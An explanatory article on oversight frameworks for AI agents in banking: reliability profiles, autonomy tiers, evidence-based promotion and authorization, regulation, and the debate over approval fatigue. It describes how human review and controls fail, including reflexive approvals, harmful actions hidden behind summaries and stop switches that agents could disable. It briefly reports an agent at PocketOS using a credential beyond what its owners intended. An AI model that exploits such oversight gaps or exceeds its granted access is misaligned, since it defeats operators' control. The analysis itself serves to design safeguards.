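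A bank that uses AI agents has to convince its board, partners and regulators that the agents will stay within their limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for this purpose. The working draft is dated September. The project is sponsored by MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Hsu formerly served as acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

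A profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model with its tools, credentials and settings at one institution. In it, the institution claims that the agent works reliably under four stated conditions:

- the autonomy tier, which is how much the agent does alone and who takes over when it can't continue;
- the domain, including the task, data, customers and jurisdiction;
- the classes of action that the agent may and may not take;
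- the controls around it, such as permissions, approval gates, spending caps and rollback.

If the agent operates outside any of these conditions, the claim no longer holds. In one of the draft's examples, a coding agent may read code, run tests and open pull requests for a bank's internal software. A person must approve every merge, and the agent may not deploy anything. If a team uses the agent on a customer-facing system, the profile provides no assurance about the result.

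The draft ranks actions in twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. It puts reading first, and rates contacting customers "hard to reverse" and moving money irreversible. Creating other agents or giving them credentials comes last, because it extends what the agent can do. An agent in a low tier can still be riskier than one in a higher tier. Judged on actions alone, an agent that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval is riskier than one that reads records with no supervision, though sensitive records would narrow the gap.

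### Who takes over at each tier

The five tiers adapt the SAE levels for driving automation.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Nearest grade of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests | Nobody needs to, because a person does the work | None |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one at a time | The person, continuously | Per-action approval |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with approval for every material action | The person, continuously | Per-action approval, or some batched approval |
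| T3 | Handles the whole task, and asks for help when unsure or when a set hazard arises | The person, after a handoff | Full delegation, with handoffs |
| T4 | Acts within limits that software enforces, with no approval at the time | The system, by reaching a safe state | Full delegation |

At T2, the approver must see the specific resource that the action will affect. In the customer clean-up, a staged list of 1,200 names would meet this condition, but a plan to delete everyone with no purchase in five years would not, even though a person approves it.

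The draft has no separate tier for the supervisory veto. A T3 agent asks for help, whereas a veto depends on a supervisor noticing the problem unprompted. A company could record a veto under the draft's controls, which include ways to interrupt an agent, but no tier includes a test of whether anyone would use it in time.

A deployment with unspecified limits or no defined fallback gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The institution must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

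### Tests for T2, T3 and T4

An agent doesn't qualify for T2 just because its settings require approval. If the logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3. A bank couldn't reasonably claim T2 if its reviewers did as badly as the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The evidence for T2 includes how long people take to approve a proposal, how often they edit or reject one, and what the approval screen shows them. These measures are ambiguous, because reviewers may reject little when the agent is very good, and a bored reviewer can wait before clicking without checking anything. A more direct test is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them, with the institution blocking the errors before they can take effect.

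The draft doesn't set a catch rate or a number of planted errors, but the binomial calculation for a clean record also applies here. If reviewers catch all of 14 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of errors like these. To support a rate of 90%, the company needs 29 planted errors with no misses. If reviewers miss one, it needs 22 planted errors to support 80%. Hsu and colleagues also want protections for staff, since an employer could use such tests to punish reviewers.

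**Handoffs at T3.** The institution measures whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long a person takes to acknowledge the request, and how long they need to take competent control. It also checks what information comes with the request, whether the agent preserves the state of the work, and what it does while it waits. If the database fails after the customer agent has made 700 deletions, an employee might acknowledge the alert in one minute but need another forty to work out which customers have lost their records. Only the second figure shows how quickly the company could recover.

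Testers need tasks near or beyond the edge of the agent's domain, where it ought to stop, refuse or ask, because timing the handoffs that occur can't reveal the ones the agent should have made but didn't.

At T4, software must block any action outside the limits, and the agent must be able to reach a safe state that the institution has defined and tested. The evidence should cover the whole response to a failure: halting dangerous actions, limiting damage, preserving data, rolling back changes and recovering fully. A tester might cut off the network halfway through a job or give the agent conflicting instructions, then check what state the agent leaves behind. The draft requires a safe state only "to the extent possible", which is realistic because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

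Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable human fallback. A company with nobody on call at night might therefore do better to tighten the agent's limits and build a good safe state than to rely on a handoff to a human.

The profile also sets pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, at every tier. For example, the coding agent must not attempt a catastrophic action during testing. Failing a floor blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is excellent. The draft does not specify the number of test runs.

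### Assurance levels and expiry

The same profile can rest on three levels of evidence.

| Level | Who tests the agent | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | Nobody; the institution compiles its documents and settings, and a named owner signs | A record of what the institution believes it has deployed |
| 2. Validated | The institution, in its own environment | Evidence that the critical controls worked under the tested conditions |
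| 3. Verified | A qualified independent assessor, using the same tests | Independence from the institution |

Even at the first level, the profile must record a conflict if the policy limits the agent to read-only access but the agent's credential also allows writing.

An institution can reach different levels on the four conditions, and its overall level is the lowest of the four. Independently tested controls therefore don't make up for approval records that nobody outside the institution has examined. Some of the evidence for the tier must always come from the institution, because only its own approval logs can show whether its staff really review the agent's proposals. An institution can also have an agent benchmarked in a shared test environment, which makes results comparable between institutions but adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in production.

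Changes that ordinarily void a profile include:

- a new domain, or a more consequential class of action;
- the removal of a critical control;
- new access;
- new ways for agents to delegate work to one another;
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour.

The profiles in the draft's two worked examples also expire after a month. Frequent retesting could be expensive at a bank such as BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a separate profile for the platform, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. Individual agents can then rely on the platform's tests, but one breach of the ceiling voids the profile of every agent that depends on it.

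The draft reports no trial. Its first planned test is whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. Hsu and colleagues list two open questions that bear on T2: which patterns in approval logs show careful review, and whether people's responses to planted errors predict their responses to unusual cases in real work. Until someone answers these, any cut-off between T2 and T3 will be a matter of judgement.

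### Promotion one skill at a time

The profile establishes an agent's tier but has no rule for moving the agent up. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes one. It gives an agent a separate tier for each skill, so the agent might send routine reminders on its own while a person still approves its refunds.

The agent first observes. In the "sandbox" tier, it produces drafts, and a supervisor reviews every one. In the "draft" tier, a person approves each output before it has any outside effect. In the "autonomous" tier, the agent acts under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

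An agent leaves the observation stage when a person authorises it. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a window of N that needed a human correction. The agent moves up a tier only if all of these hold:

ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago)

ρ(now) ≤ τ

Q = 1, if the company has a validated quality scorer

H = 1

The threshold τ is the highest correction rate the company will accept. Q is 1 if a large enough share of the latest outputs meets a quality standard, and H is 1 if a person has explicitly authorised the promotion. Suppose each window contains 100 outputs, τ is 5%, and an agent needed 12, 9, 6 and then 4 corrections in successive windows. Its correction rate has fallen from 12% to 4%, so it qualifies if it passes the quality check and a manager explicitly authorises the promotion.

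An agent automatically loses its tier if its correction rate rises above a second threshold or its inputs become too unfamiliar. To regain the tier, it must meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation. Promotion is harder than demotion because wrongly promoting an agent can cause harm, while wrongly demoting it takes some staff time.

Read literally, the formula's requirement to improve blocks promotion for an agent that has needed no corrections in any window, because its correction rate can't fall. An agent can also meet the requirement by chance. If its true correction rate stays at 5%, its latest window of 100 outputs will need fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier about 43% of the time. A firm upper limit on the correction rate, measured over more outputs, would be a better test.

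Weber and Taneja acknowledge that ρ also falls when reviewers stop checking, which is a more serious weakness. They recommend monitoring reviewers and periodically planting errors, but the formula includes neither. The problem gets worse after promotion to the autonomous tier, because people then see only exceptions. If the customer agent wrongly deleted sixty records without raising an exception, its correction rate would stay at zero and the automatic demotion wouldn't trigger. The company would have to keep checking a random sample of the agent's work for ρ to reflect such errors.

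The pilot tested the quality of the agent's outputs, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and another AI model as the judge. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned an expert's methods. The pilot did not test whether the promotion rule identifies agents that are safe to run unsupervised, or whether demotion happens soon enough.

### Authority that follows the evidence

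*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses changes in circumstances after an agent's promotion. It treats a test result as valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and as applicable if current conditions match those of the test. A valid result can therefore stop being applicable when conditions change.

The company first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Software then calculates how much of that authority the applicable evidence supports under the company's policy, and recalculates when something relevant changes. The agent can't widen its authority by claiming to be ready or by learning a new skill, and it must not be able to change the decisions about which evidence counts.

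In the main test, a simulated trading agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state that the agent's evaluations hadn't covered, the software limited the agent to proposing paper trades of up to $1,000, which needed human approval. The agent itself hadn't changed, and it regained its authority when the market returned to normal.

Another test checked whether the software would reject actions authorised under old permissions. The software numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches the number to every action it authorises. When an order authorised under version 1 arrived after version 2 had taken effect, the gateway rejected it before it reached the simulated broker. This would help with a batch that sits in a queue while conditions change. The prototype has no check for cases where the agent's authority is unchanged but the facts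 behind an approval are out of date, such as when the customer places an order on Tuesday, after the company approved Monday's deletion list.

Shajari also applied two policies to the same evidence after the same market change. One cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the other kept live trading with a limit of $5,000. Since the evidence was the same, the difference came from the choices of the people who wrote the policies.

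The six test scenarios all used one trading system, and they show that the software follows its rules but don't show that the rules prevent losses. The method also depends on somebody recording the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. If the company tested its customer agent before it began selling through the reseller, those results should no longer apply after the first reseller sale. But the software would detect this only if somebody had recorded the assumption that the database contains every sale.

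| Proposal | What widens authority | What narrows it | What people must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Reliability Profile | A new profile with evidence for the higher tier | A voiding change, or logs that show reflexive approval | Floors, catch rates and how long a profile lasts |
| The Digital Apprentice | A falling correction rate and a person's authorisation | A high correction rate or unfamiliar inputs | Window size, quality standard and both correction thresholds |
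| Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization | Applicable evidence, up to a ceiling | Evidence that no longer applies, or a stricter policy | The ceiling and the limits attached to each state of the evidence |

A company can make these choices less arbitrary with the earlier cost model, but the tolerable loss itself remains a choice.

### Binding law and official advice

Most official statements about AI agents are advice. The main binding rule on human oversight covers only some uses.

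| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law for high-risk systems, from its application date | People who can understand, override and stop the system |
| Guidance from six cyber agencies, May 2026 | Advice | Low-risk tasks only, gradual deployment, and human approval for high-impact actions |
| Singapore's framework for agents, 2026 | Voluntary | Human approval at significant checkpoints |
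| US banking guidance SR 26-2, April 2026 | Supervisory guidance | No model risk requirements for agents, which it leaves out |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that tidies a customer database would probably fall outside Article 14. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

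These powers are closer to a supervisory veto than to approval of each action. The Act comes closest to requiring approval for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also doesn't define levels of autonomy or specify how often a supervisor must succeed in stopping a mistake, so a system with a stop button could comply even if nobody presses it in time.

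Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend expanding an agent's access and independence in phases, and withdrawing both after failures. They say a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and that any request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.

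The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. This seems to conflict with T3, where the agent decides when it needs help. The two are compatible if the company writes a fixed list of actions that always need approval and lets the agent ask for help with others.

The guidance suggests approval by several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes. High-stakes actions also need a person's approval.

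The framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. The third can catch a problem that the type of action doesn't reveal. For example, deleting one customer record may be routine, but deleting 1,200 in a night is unusual. Singapore's central bank published a reference model for financial agents in July 2026. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks the agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action runs.

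**US banks.** Model risk guidance describes how banks should test and monitor the models they rely on. Hsu and colleagues report that federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the version they issued in April 2026 and referred banks to their broader risk-management practices. This gives banks flexibility but no specific expectations for agents. Hsu and colleagues call this a vacuum, and their own proposal would help to fill it.

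### The dispute over human approval

Officials want consequential actions to keep requiring human approval, but developers answer that people stop checking when the prompts are frequent. In responses to a 2026 US consultation on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity described this approval fatigue as a weakness, and Microsoft argued for sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions for review. Google DeepMind researchers have warned that attackers could cause this fatigue, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

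These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the six agencies don't ask for approval of every action. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a night would need about eight approvals, which would take a person about 40 minutes at five minutes each. Jobs such as the customer clean-up, with its 1,200 emails, would need batched approval instead.

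Asking people for approval less often won't make their approval effective if they still can't judge what they are approving. Neither side has direct evidence about the case that matters most, in which a responsible employee takes the time to examine one important action.

The sides disagree about whether a model may give the approval. Claude Code's automated reviewer can allow a destructive action if the user asked for exactly that action. Anthropic can argue that the user has already approved it, but someone who types "force-push this branch" may not know whose work it will overwrite. The approval that the agencies recommend would give them a chance to find out. A reasonable compromise is to ask again only when the company can't reverse the result.

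### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face took a stronger position in a 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that risks to safety are the most serious because people could die. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by checking the warning against other systems.

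Their argument covers less than full delegation. By "fully autonomous" they mean agents that can write and run their own code beyond the limits people have set. An agent that makes up to 100 deletions a night through a restricted database account isn't autonomous in this sense, because it can't change its account or its limit. Many coding agents do write and run their own code, so whether the argument applies to them depends on whether the sandbox contains them. The agent at PocketOS found a credential that its owners didn't know it could use, which suggests that a company can give an agent this kind of autonomy without intending to.

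The claim that risk rises with autonomy is most convincing when everything else stays the same. In practice, companies often change an agent's limits along with its autonomy, and an unsupervised agent with narrow permissions can do less damage than a supervised one with access to everything. Some work also leaves no time for approval. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud systems, which must accept or decline a payment within milliseconds.

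The 1980 example supports independent checks as well as human ones. People avoided disaster because they had other data to compare with the warning and time to compare it. An approver who sees only the agent's own summary has neither, while a program that compares a deletion list with the reseller's accounts has the other data. Still, people can question an assumption that nobody thought to write into a program, and that is a good reason to keep them involved where a mistake could be catastrophic.

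### What the two sides share

Almost everyone in this dispute would keep a person involved in the most consequential actions. This includes Anthropic, which has done much to reduce approval prompts.

They also agree that an agent shouldn't be able to grant itself more authority. Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise each promotion, Shajari keeps the ceiling outside the agent's control, and the six agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. All of them would withdraw authority when the evidence worsens.

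Officials and developers both want stop controls that agents can't disable. Singapore's authority recommends placing the off-switch in a part of the system that the agent can't reach. Huawei forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a program.

The six agencies also recommend being able to reverse an agent's actions. Google Cloud suggests grouping actions into bundles that a company can undo as a unit. In the customer clean-up, a bundle could contain one customer's deletion and the matching email, and the company could undo both while it still held the email in an outbox.
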